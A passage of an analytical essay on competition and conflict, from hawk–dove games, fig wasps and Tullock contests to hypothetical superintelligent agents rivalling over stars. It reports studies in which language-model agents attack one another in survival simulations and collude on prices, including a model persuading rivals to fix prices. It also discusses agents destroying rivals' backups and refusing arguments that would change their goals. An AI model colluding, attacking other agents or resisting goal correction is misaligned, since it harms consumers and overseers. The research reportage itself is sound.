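Whether selection favours restraint depends on how the prize compares with what the loser could gain later in life. When Maynard Smith and Price made retreat lose as many points as a serious injury, hawk became the best strategy. An animal faces these conditions if it fights only once in its life, with all its offspring at stake. Raising the penalty for injury to 500 points, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, would favour more cautious strategies. A high chance of injury can have the opposite effect. If each dangerous attack disabled the opponent 90% of the time instead of 10%, whoever attacked first would usually win, and hawk would again be stable.

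About 6% of red deer stags that fight during a mating season are permanently injured. This is a low rate for animals that weigh about 330 pounds and carry sharp antlers, but stags have several mating seasons, so the risk accumulates. If the risk were the same and independent each season, a stag that fought in five seasons would have about a 27% chance of permanent injury.

Some male fig wasps fight far more destructively. In 1979, the biologist W. D. Hamilton described wingless males whose jaws could cut a rival in two. One fig contained 15 females, 12 uninjured males and 42 males that were dead or dying from their wounds. The wingless males never leave the fig where they hatch, so a male that retreats from a fight cannot find mates elsewhere.

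Stuart West and colleagues compared fig wasp species in 2001 and found that males fought less in species where they had more future chances to mate. How closely the males were related made no detectable difference. Shared genes can favor restraint between brothers, but when brothers compete for the same few females inside one fig, a male that spares one brother may deprive another of a mating.

### How often mammals kill their own kind

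*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) covers causes of death in 1,024 mammal species. Animals were reported to kill members of their own species in almost 40% of these species, but such killings made up only about 0.30% of deaths on average, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The rate was higher in social and territorial species, and it differed sharply between close relatives such as chimpanzees and bonobos. Gómez and colleagues used humans' position in the mammal family tree to predict that about 2% of human deaths would be killings by other humans, roughly the rate they found in prehistoric bands and tribes.

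Species vary widely around the average. In a chart reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), meerkats have the highest rate, with more than 19% killed by other meerkats. Miguel Verdú told UGRDivulga, the University of Granada's science news service, that lethal violence among humans rose greatly in chiefdoms and fell to very low levels in more complex societies.

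These figures measure only killing, so an animal that loses its territory and starves counts as a death from starvation. They also include infanticide and cannibalism, where the victim may be unable to fight back, which makes them a poor measure of how dangerous contests between equals are. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, separated these kinds of violence in 100 types of primate and found that mild aggression was only weakly related to killing.

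The risk to the attacker seems to matter more. Majolo and colleagues note that adults are more likely to kill another adult when they greatly outnumber it. Lions, wolves, spotted hyenas and chimpanzees can kill adults of their own species at very little risk, according to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*. The hawk–dove game leaves this out because its contests are always one against one. When several attackers can attack a lone rival together, its ability to fight back no longer deters them much.

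### How rivals become parts of one body

Selection can also reduce conflict by joining rivals into a larger unit. Biologists call the most important cases major transitions. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) reviews them. Genes that once copied themselves separately became linked in chromosomes. Free-living microbes moved into other cells and became mitochondria, which now supply those cells with energy. Single cells formed animals, and some insects formed colonies in which most members don't reproduce.

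Turney argues that a union of this kind generally needs a mechanism that enforces cooperation. For example, some of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the host cell's genome, so the mitochondria can no longer live alone. Competition continues inside the new unit, but it can benefit the whole. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) describe how a developing mammal produces too many cells and keeps those that have formed the right connections.

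In 1995 the biologist Steven Frank published a model of how such enforcement could evolve. Let *z* be how hard one member of a group tries to grab a larger share for itself, from 0 to 1, and let z̄ be the group's average. The member's success is

*w* = (*z* / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

A group member's success depends on its share of what the group produces and on how much the group produces. Its share grows with the effort it puts into grabbing, *z*, relative to the others' effort, but the group's output shrinks as everyone grabs more. Effort settles at *z* = 1 − *r*, where *r* is how similar a member is to its group on average, counting itself. In a group of four unrelated members, *r* is 0.25, so *z* settles at 0.75 and each member ends up with only 0.25 of what it could have had if nobody had grabbed.

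Frank then let members give up some of their own success to suppress each other's grabbing. If complete suppression takes 10% of each member's success, each member of a group of four gets 0.9 instead of 0.25. Policing can spread from a low level if *r* is less than the fraction of success left after complete suppression, which is 0.9 here. Close relatives with an *r* of 0.95 would not evolve it, because they already grab so little that policing would use up more success than it saved. Strangers can therefore form a cooperative group if policing one another takes little of their success.

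Honeybee workers police each other by eating eggs that other workers lay. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. The queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker shares a quarter of its genes with the queen's sons, on average, but only an eighth with a half-sister's son. It therefore passes on more of its genes by eating other workers' eggs and leaving the queen's alone. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that workers removed nearly all worker-laid eggs within a day but left most of the queen's. Only about one male bee in a thousand is a worker's son.

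Cancer is a failure of policing. A cancerous cell escapes the signals that control growth and, for a while, leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Most of these lineages die with the body, but a few survive by spreading to new hosts. One canine tumour spreads between dogs during mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years. A cell that can move to another body no longer depends on keeping the first one alive.

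Even perfect policing only makes peace within the unit. Wolves consist of extremely cooperative cells, but this does not stop them killing other wolves.

### Why one winner need not take everything

If the best competitor always displaced the rest, even limited fighting would end with a single kind of agent. Under the principle of competitive exclusion, two species can't coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both in the same way, because the slightly better competitor eventually drives out the other.

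A standard model shows how much difference a little separation makes. Suppose species A could sustain 100 individuals alone and species B could sustain 90. Let α be how much an individual of one species reduces the room for the other, compared with one of the other species' own members. If both survive, their numbers must satisfy

*N*ₐ + α*N*ᵦ = 100 and *N*ᵦ + α*N*ₐ = 90

If α = 1, the two use the same resources, and A drives B to extinction. If α = 0.5, A settles at about 73 and B at about 53. B, the weaker competitor, survives with any α below 0.9. A species' niche, the combination of resources and conditions it uses, can thus protect it from a stronger rival.

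Millidge uses plankton to argue that intense competition need not make everything alike. The ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, rather than a single "uber-plankton", even though they live on sunlight in water that looks much the same everywhere. One reason he gives is that an organism has a limited energy budget and can't be best at everything. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others. Selection can also depend on how common a type is. When one species dominates, its enemies gain by specialising against it, which helps its rarer rivals.

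The hawk–dove game is an example of frequency dependence, since hawks do well only while they are rare. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested a different explanation for how plankton species coexist, which is that conditions in the water change before any species has had time to eliminate the others. If he is right, plankton are less useful as evidence about a stable environment, where one species could have enough time to do so.

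Diversity is also poor evidence of how individuals fare. Billions of plankton die every day in an ocean that keeps its variety. Among superintelligent agents, great variety might not even mean that more than one agent is left, because a single agent could build a specialised machine for every niche. But niches could help B survive beside a stronger A. If A's collectors around the star give off waste heat, B could run on that heat and take nothing that A wants.

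### Running to stay in place

Species that coexist can still be under constant pressure to adapt. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that species must keep evolving just to survive, because their competitors, prey and parasites are evolving too. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

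Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that as cheetahs became faster, their prey came under pressure to become faster too, which in turn put pressure on cheetahs. Both may end up no better off. Trees in a dense forest face a similar problem without any violence. If all of them were half as tall, each would get about the same sunlight and grow far less wood, but a single short tree among tall ones would be shaded.

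Arms races don't always go on forever. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that in two-player zero-sum games, such as many board games, highly skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Innovation then stalls. Physical trade-offs can also stop a race, since a cheetah built only for speed would have little strength left for anything else. But if both sides are still putting a lot of resources into competing when the race stops, the waste continues, because neither can safely cut back alone.

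### Language models competing for food or mates

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) tested whether the kind of pressure artificial agents face affects how they treat each other. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a grid with patches of food. Each turn, an agent chose an action, such as gathering, moving, trading or attacking. Each turn also used up some of its food, and an agent that ran out died.

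In two runs with a food cost of 2 units per turn, the agents attacked each other 76 and 85 times in 60 turns, and only three and four of them survived. In a further run with the same food cost, eight agents could propose reproduction and the other eight could accept or refuse. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. The agents tried to reproduce 17 times and produced three offspring.

| | Survival runs | Mate-choice run |
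|---|---|---|
| **Number of runs** | 2 | 1 |
| **Grid** | 9 × 9 | 7 × 7 |
| **Turns** | 60 | 40 |
| **Attacks** | 76 and 85 | 0 |
| **Alive at the end** | 3 and 4 of 16 | 12 of 19 |

The difference is striking, but its cause is unclear. The mate-choice run also differed in grid size, game length and available actions, and its agents could send messages, unlike those in the survival runs. Four earlier runs with the same food cost produced 58, 10, 22 and 33 attacks, so the number varies widely even without mate choice. Seven of the 19 agents in the mate-choice run died, although Pasichnyk describes mate choice as a pressure under which all agents survive.

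The wording of the prompt may matter too, since the agents in the survival runs were told they were in "a survival arena". In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found that wording had a large effect on GPT-4o. They placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the normal prompt, but in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked under either prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time under both. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so smaller differences mean little.

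Neither experiment tested natural selection. The agents' behaviour came from the models' training, not from inheriting strategies that had worked for their ancestors. Biology also gives little reason to think that competition for mates is generally peaceful, since red deer stags and fig wasps fight over mates. In Pasichnyk's simulation, a proposer couldn't win a mate by driving away its rivals, because the chooser could still refuse. That rule, rather than mate choice itself, may have made attacks pointless.

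### Agents with copies and backups

Across these cases, restraint is most likely when an injury would harm a contestant more than the prize would help it, victims can fight back, rivals can judge each other's strength, and losers have later chances to reproduce. Several of these conditions would change for agents that can copy themselves and store backups.

A backup makes injury cheaper. An agent that loses a body could restore itself and lose only the hardware and whatever it had learned since its last backup. In the hawk–dove game with a prize of 4, lowering the cost of injury has this effect:

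| Cost of injury | Share playing hawk | Contests that end in injury | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| **5** | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| **4** | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
| **0.1** | 100% | 100% | 1.95 |

As injuries become easier to recover from, fights become more common, but eventually also less harmful to the fighters. The worst case is in between, when the fighters' backups are good enough to encourage fighting but not to undo the damage. Even near-perfect backups would not protect bystanders or the energy collectors around a disputed star.

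A rival that wanted a lasting victory would also try to destroy the backups. If it could find all of them, losing would be as serious as if there were no backups, and there would be a strong reason to strike first. Hiding backups in many places would weaken that reason, because the victim could return and retaliate. Retaliation kept hawks out in the 1973 simulation, so well-hidden backups might support restraint even though they make each injury less serious.

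Copies of an agent could judge each other's strength very accurately, but identical copies would find no difference in strength to settle a dispute. They could settle it by an arbitrary convention instead. If the copy with the lower serial number always won, those with high numbers would become desperados, with little to lose by fighting. A fresh coin toss for each dispute would avoid this, at least while there were many disputes and no single one decided everything.

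Copies with a shared goal may not need a convention. Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019), in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae*, studied a wasp whose eggs each divide into many genetically identical larvae. They argue that when female soldiers kill male larvae in large numbers, this is adaptive even for the males that die. A copy might likewise accept its own deletion if this helped the others reach their goal. But copies that each wanted to be in charge would be more like the fig wasps, which fought despite being related.

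The hardest condition for such agents to maintain is that losers have a future to protect. An agent that could live for billions of years would have a lot to lose, so it would have reason to be cautious as long as it could expect a share of resources later. While empty stars remain within reach, an agent that yields one can settle another. Once every star has a permanent owner, all three of Grafen's conditions could hold, and each new copy of an agent without a star would have little reason to respect the owners.

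## When does economic rivalry create wealth, and when does it waste it?

Animals fight mostly over things that already exist. Superintelligent agents could also compete as firms do, by making things that others want, which can leave more for everyone. Economists have studied when this happens and when rivals use up what they are competing for.

### What a competitive market promises

Under certain conditions, a market in equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. To prove it, suppose another allocation would leave one agent, B, better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, B's share must cost more than B can spend, or B would already have bought it. Every other agent's share must cost at least as much as that agent spends now, or the agent could have been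 just as satisfied for less and used the savings to buy more. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the current one. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at these prices, so they cannot supply it.

The theorem does not guarantee a fair outcome. An allocation in which A owns everything and B owns nothing may also be Pareto optimal. The proof also assumes that agents always want a little more of something. An agent that owned a star and had a use for only 40 of its 100 units of energy might let the rest radiate away, even if others wanted it.

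The other conditions are harder to meet. Property must be secure, because if B can seize A's energy, A will spend some of it on guards. Trade must not harm outsiders. When A sells energy from collectors that shade a planet, the price doesn't include the harm to the planet. Buyers must know what they are getting, or sellers who skimp on quality will win by charging less. Terse guessing spread in a similar way in the simulated market that paid for any answer, right or wrong. Nobody can have market power, because if A owns the only star within reach, it can gain by selling less energy at a higher price. Joseph Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald showed in 1986 that markets with imperfect information are generally inefficient, even compared with what a government with the same information could achieve.

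Economists discuss the last three conditions at length but often take secure property for granted. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that this is a serious omission, because the losses from insecure property and from protecting it far exceed the usual estimates of the waste caused by taxes and trade barriers. They include losses from lobbying and lawsuits as well as violence, since in all three each side spends resources to cancel out the other's efforts.

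### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of such contests in 1980. Several rivals want a prize worth *V*. Each spends what it likes, nobody gets its spending back, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one rival spends *x* and the others spend *y* between them, it can expect

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

Spending one more unit raises the first term by about *V* × *y* / (*x* + *y*)², and the rival should keep spending until this falls to 1. If there are *n* identical rivals, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

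*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

Together they spend *n* times as much, or *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of 100 units:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **3** | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| **10** | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| **100** | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As more rivals enter a contest, each spends less, but together they waste more. If the prize is worth 100 units and entering takes one unit, rivals will keep entering until there are ten. Together they will use up ten units on entering and 90 on competing, which is the full value of the prize.

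The waste depends on how strongly spending affects the result. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula for contests in which each extra bit of effort takes more resources than the last. If doubling the effort quadruples the resources needed, two rivals waste a quarter of the prize, and any number of rivals waste at most half. If instead the biggest spender always wins, two rivals waste the whole prize on average, because in the only equilibrium each spends a random amount between zero and the prize's value. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent Seeking Contests* calculates that two such rivals together spend more than the prize is worth half the time, falling to 44% of the time as the number of rivals grows.

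Rivals can waste more when they take turns, because an early mover spends heavily to discourage the others. The order makes no difference with two rivals, but *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a few rivals are enough to use up nearly the whole prize when each sees what earlier ones have spent. Solving the model for a prize of 100 units gives total spending of 79 with three rivals and 91 with four. It would take eleven rivals moving at once to waste as much as four moving in sequence.

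Many contests consist of a series of battles. If an early victory gives a lasting advantage, the loser becomes discouraged and both sides spend less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that wasteful spending approaches the full value of the prize when random shocks, such as new technologies, keep wiping out the leader's advantage. These shocks do give latecomers a chance, whereas a lasting lead may go to whoever was lucky at the start.

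Good courts reduce waste by making spending less useful to the wrong side. Suppose A owns a star worth 100 units and B disputes the claim. In the version of the model that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, each side's spending on lawyers equals the star's value times A's chance of winning times B's chance, where both chances assume equal spending. If those chances were even, each side would spend 25 units. If the true owner had a 90% chance, each would spend only 9. With a court that was 99% reliable, they would waste about 2 units between them.

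### What people do in these contests

People usually waste more than the model predicts. In an experiment published in 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. In equilibrium each person would spend $2, but they spent $2.24 on average. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 such experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found significant overspending in 28. Median spending was 72% above the equilibrium amount.

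Larger groups overspent by more. In one experiment, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Nine players should spend eight-ninths of the prize, so the group of nine spent almost three times what it was worth.

Some of this seems to be error. Sheremeta ran four-player contests in which equilibrium spending was 22.5 units. Players with 60 units to spend spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0, as we would expect if some chose almost at random. But the larger budget also made players richer, which might have had the same effect. Some people also like to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of players still paid for a chance to win it.

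Superintelligent agents would presumably make fewer mistakes, which would bring their spending down to the equilibrium level. But with ten rivals, spending at that level already wastes 90% of the prize. And an agent that valued winning for its own sake would overspend however well it calculated.

### When the effort is worth something to others

Whether resources used in competition are wasted depends on what they produce. Employees who compete for a promotion by working harder also increase their firm's output, and competing athletes entertain a crowd. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests that bring no benefit to third parties.

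Suppose A and B compete for a contract worth 100 units by improving their designs for energy collectors, and each puts in 25 units of effort. If each unit of effort brings customers two units of benefit and customers can use both designs, the total benefit is 100. If customers can use only the winner's design, the benefit is 50, which just equals the effort A and B put in. If A and B had put the same effort into lobbying whoever awards the contract, customers might have gained nothing.

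Whether restraint is good depends partly on whether the rivalry produces something other people would use. If ten rivals agree not to arm, they save 90 units and need not hurt anyone. An agreement among ten inventors to stop inventing would save the same 90 units, but it would hurt everyone who would have used the inventions.

### Producing or seizing

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Hirshleifer writes that people can make a living by producing and trading or by taking what others have made, just as a runner can win a race by running faster or by tripping an opponent. He thought economists had studied the first way and neglected the second, although both involve scarce resources and rational choice. Even peaceful agents must divide their efforts between the two if others might attack.

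In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) sets out a simple version of Hirshleifer's model. Two parties, A and B, each have 100 units of resources, which they can turn into weapons or goods. All the goods go into a common pot. The parties either divide the pot in proportion to their weapons or fight over it, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of the weapons. Weapons have no value in themselves. In equilibrium, each party puts 50 units into weapons and ends up with 50 units of goods, half of what it would have had if property were secure.

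How much they arm depends on how decisive weapons are. Let *m* be this decisiveness, so that an agent with twice as many weapons as its rival has odds of 2 to the power *m*:

| Decisiveness | Odds with twice the weapons | Weapons each | Goods each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.4 to 1 | 33 | 67 |
| **1** | 2 to 1 | 50 | 50 |
| **2** | 4 to 1 | 67 | 33 |

An agent that is bad at producing also has more reason to seize goods, because it gives up fewer goods for each weapon. Suppose *m* is 1 and B learns to make two goods from every unit of resources, while A still makes one. A now puts 62 units into weapons and B puts in 44. The pot grows from 100 goods to 150, but A gets 88, which is 38 more than before, while B gets 62, which is only 12 more.

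Skaperdas warns that this result depends on the model's simple form of production, though he thinks the tendency is general. His example is the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer and more productive states. He also cites work by Francisco Gonzalez showing that an agent may be better off rejecting a better technology, even if it is free. Insecure property can therefore hold back invention as well as divert resources into arms.

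### Rules and talent

The economist William Baumol made a related argument about people in 1990. He thought societies differ in how many enterprising people they have, but much more in what those people find worthwhile. They may build businesses, seek privileges at court, or lead private armies. In ancient Rome, a man could gain wealth honourably through land, moneylending or politics, but trade and industry carried a stigma. In imperial China, the most able people spent years preparing for the civil service examinations, because office brought riches and officials could take a merchant's property. In medieval Europe, ambitious nobles fought for land. Baumol concluded that changing the rules is easier than changing people's ambitions, and may achieve more.

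Some evidence fits this. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reported in 1991 that countries where more students took engineering grew faster, while those where more took law grew more slowly. This is only a correlation, and growth could itself create jobs for engineers.

If Baumol is right, greater ability magnifies whatever the rules reward, whether useful or harmful. But enterprising agents can also change the rules. An agent able to outwit every regulator might find it more profitable to rewrite the rules than to compete under them.

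### Competition and innovation

Even where rivals can gain only by producing, more competition may not lead to more innovation. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors proposed in 2005 that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, like an upside-down U. Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns 100, while two equally advanced firms earn 40 each if competition is weak and 10 each if it is fierce. If one of the equal firms pulls ahead, it gains 60 when competition is weak and 90 when it is fierce, so competition gives it more reason to innovate. But a laggard that earns nothing gains 40 by catching up when competition is weak and only 10 when it is fierce, so competition gives it less reason to innovate.

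Whether more competition stimulates or discourages firms depends on how much there already is. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms are content to stay that way, so many industries consist of such firms, and a little more competition stimulates them. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead, so most industries consist of a leader and a laggard, and more competition mainly discourages the laggards.

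Aghion and his co-authors tested how competition affects innovation in 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and took low profit margins as a sign of competition. Patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Because successful innovation also raises profits, they also used changes from outside the industry, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

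Later tests have not settled the matter. Juan Correa reanalysed the same data in 2012 and found that competition was associated with more innovation until the early 1980s but had no clear relationship with it afterwards. He linked the change to the creation of a new American patent court in 1982. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Studies of Chinese imports also disagree. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that the imports led European firms to innovate more, while David Autor and colleagues found that they reduced patenting by American firms.

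A 2018 laboratory experiment by Aghion and other colleagues supports the mechanism better than it supports the overall curve. Under competition, players who were level invested more in innovation, while those who were behind invested less. So the effect of competition may depend largely on how far apart the rivals are. Among superintelligent agents, small differences in the speed of self-improvement could create large gaps, leaving most agents far behind with little reason to invest in innovation.

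### Two reforms of English hospitals

Competition can also improve one aspect of a product at the expense of another. England's National Health Service introduced hospital competition twice under different rules, so the two periods can be usefully compared.

In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with health authorities and groups of family doctors, and could negotiate prices. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting times, but little information about the quality of care was published. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) compared hospitals that had many nearby rivals with hospitals that had few, during and after the period when the government encouraged competition. They measured quality by the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of an emergency admission. Competition appeared to raise this death rate, although it also shortened waiting times.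 Hospitals probably saved money on aspects of care that buyers could not see.

From 2006, patients could choose among several hospitals, and the government set the price of each treatment, so a hospital could no longer attract patients by being cheaper. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared the years before and after this change and found that heart-attack deaths fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Hospitals did not spend more to achieve this. Zack Cooper and colleagues (2011) had reached a similar conclusion about deaths.

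Allyson Pollock and other critics objected in *The Lancet* that people having a heart attack don't shop around for a hospital, so choice could hardly have saved them. Hospitals with many rivals are also mostly in cities, where treatment might have improved sooner for other reasons, such as the spread of emergency procedures to reopen blocked arteries. Defenders of the studies replied that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a whole hospital is run. In 2015 Bloom, Propper and two colleagues gave this some support by showing that hospitals with an additional rival were better managed. To separate cause from effect, they used the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies.

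Patients who could choose their hospital did not clearly benefit. Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani found in 2021 that, after the 2006 reform, hip and knee patients at hospitals with more rivals were more likely to need emergency readmission. This may be because hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price and did not want to attract more patients. The two reforms suggest that price competition is risky when buyers can't judge quality, but they don't show that fixing prices is enough to make competition safe.

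### Too little competition

Rivals can also do harm by ceasing to compete. Suppose a machine costs 20 to make, and 100 − *P* buyers want one at a price of *P*. Competing sellers drive the price down to 20 and sell 80 machines. Sellers that act together charge 60 and sell 40, for a profit of 1,600. Buyers lose 2,400, of which 1,600 goes to the sellers and 800 goes to no one, because 40 machines that buyers valued above their cost are no longer sold.

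Two sellers can keep the price at 60 without a contract if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Each earns 800 a period by sharing the market. A seller that cuts its price slightly can take almost the whole 1,600 once, but the other then cuts too and profits vanish. Cutting is unprofitable if each seller values the next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. With *n* sellers the required fraction is 1 − 1/*n*, or 90% for ten. Software makes this condition easier to meet, since a program that detects a price cut within seconds leaves little time to profit from it.

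Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. In a simulated market, two programs that could not communicate raised their profits most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other retaliated, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that the outcome depends on how the programs learn. Prices stayed near the competitive level when the programs also considered what they would have earned at other prices.

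Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to use such software.

Language models can arrive at high prices without long training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected them greatly. The models' explanations suggested that they kept prices high to avoid a price war.

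In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that seller agents in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more readily than others. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, a 2026 study by Tian found that two agents could coordinate their prices when a third model advised both on strategy. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded rival models to charge common prices in a simulated vending machine competition. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

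All of these are simulations with few sellers and no customers who might resist high prices. They also leave out new firms, which often bring high prices down by undercutting existing sellers. But they make it doubtful that a market of artificial agents would stay competitive just because the agents had different owners.

### Rivals that no court stands above

Courts and regulators maintain much of what the welfare theorem assumes. They protect property, make polluters pay, punish fraud and break up cartels. Independent superintelligent agents would have to do all this themselves, or find reasons to respect one another's property without enforcement.

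Agents might still trade peacefully in the shadow of their weapons, but peace would not necessarily make them disarm. Skaperdas compares what two agents spend on weapons under different expectations. Suppose the disputed prize is 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them:

| What the agents expect | Weapons each | Net gain each |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 20 | 20 |
| **A deal that divides everything in proportion to weapons** | 25 | 25 |
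| **A deal that divides 80 units by weapons and 20 equally** | 20 | 30 |

Two rivals arm most when they expect to divide everything by strength without fighting, because a war would leave less to win. Both gain if they divide the 20 units that a war would have destroyed equally rather than by strength. A custom of ignoring threats would save even more, but neither rival can rely on it if the other could arm and then demand a new division.

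Some rivalries may not be stable. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, modelled rivals that fight over resources rather than finished goods. In his model, anarchy lasts only if the returns to additional fighting fall quickly and everyone has enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to complete disorder. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, treated each side as a group whose members must be induced to fight and reached the opposite result, that production continues even when fighting is highly decisive. A superintelligent agent made up of loyal copies would not have to induce them to fight, so it would resemble Hirshleifer's single-minded rivals more than Hausken's groups.

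Long lives may not help either. Repeated dealings can support cooperation, but the longer agents live, the longer the winner of a war benefits from removing its rival for good. In an example from Skaperdas, two agents share 100 units in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 units per period on weapons. Peace leaves each with 30 units a period. War leaves each with an average of 20 in the first period, after allowing for destruction, but the winner then gets all 100 units in the second and no longer needs weapons, so the second period is worth an average of 50 to each agent. War is the better choice for both if they value the second period more than half as much as the first.

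With endless further periods instead of one, war would already be better when each period counted for more than a third as much as the one before. Both agents would do better still to stay at peace without weapons, which would bring each 50 units in every period. But each would need to be sure that the other was not secretly arming.

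## Can rivalry be confined to ideas, and is it harmless there?

A and B could do without weapons if they settled their differences by argument. The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists already do something like this. An animal that acts on a mistaken expectation may die of it, but a scientist can write the expectation down, test it and drop it if it fails. As Popper put it, our theories can die in our place, so selection still operates, but on theories instead of the people who hold them.

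John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people gain from open dispute even when they are right. A silenced opinion may be true or partly true. If it is false, people who never hear it defended come to hold their own view as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. The economist Friedrich Hayek added in a 1968 lecture that competition is a way of discovering things nobody yet knows, and that a contest would be pointless if everyone could tell in advance who would win.

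Ideas suit this kind of rivalry because one agent can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and because an agent survives losing an argument. Suppose A's collectors gather 50 units of energy a year, and B shows that a different coating would raise this to 60. A loses the argument but gains 10 units a year by using the new coating. B loses nothing, unless it wanted A to stay weak.

This works for beliefs but not for goals. If B talks A out of wanting its enormous computation, then, judged by its earlier goals, A has lost what it cared about most. An agent that foresaw this loss might refuse to listen.

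### What stays scarce

Ideas can spread without limit, but those who judge them have limited attention. Suppose an audience has time to examine 100 proposals a year and picks them at random. If A submits 900 and B submits 100, the audience will spend about 90% of its time on A's. This is Tullock's contest again, with proposals in place of spending. Agents that can copy themselves could produce proposals much faster than anyone could read them.

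Credit is scarce because only one agent can be first. Followers are scarce if joining A's school means leaving B's. Accepted ideas also affect how resources are used. If a community of agents believes A's theory, it may build the instrument A proposed instead of the one B proposed. If the argument decides who gets the star's energy, then the argument is another way of dividing 100 units.

Rivalry for credit can be useful, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose nine researchers want to solve a problem. One method has a 60% chance of being right, another has a 30% chance, and they cannot both be right. If everyone backs the more promising method, the group has a 60% chance of success. If the researchers want credit and those on the winning method share it equally, six will choose the first method and three the second, since each can expect a tenth of the credit either way.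 The group's chance of success rises to 90%. Agents that shared a goal could agree to divide the work this way, but rivals can do so without an agreement.

### Races between laboratories

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins compete for credit and leave unusually good records. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with dates and objective measures of its quality. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein used these records to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect a race.

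They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only facts that scientists could have known beforehand. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

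Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These teams publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. Quality fell with potential in their work too, but less steeply. From the difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. On low-potential proteins, structural-genomics groups and other researchers produced work of similar quality. In a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran in several fields, scientists chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

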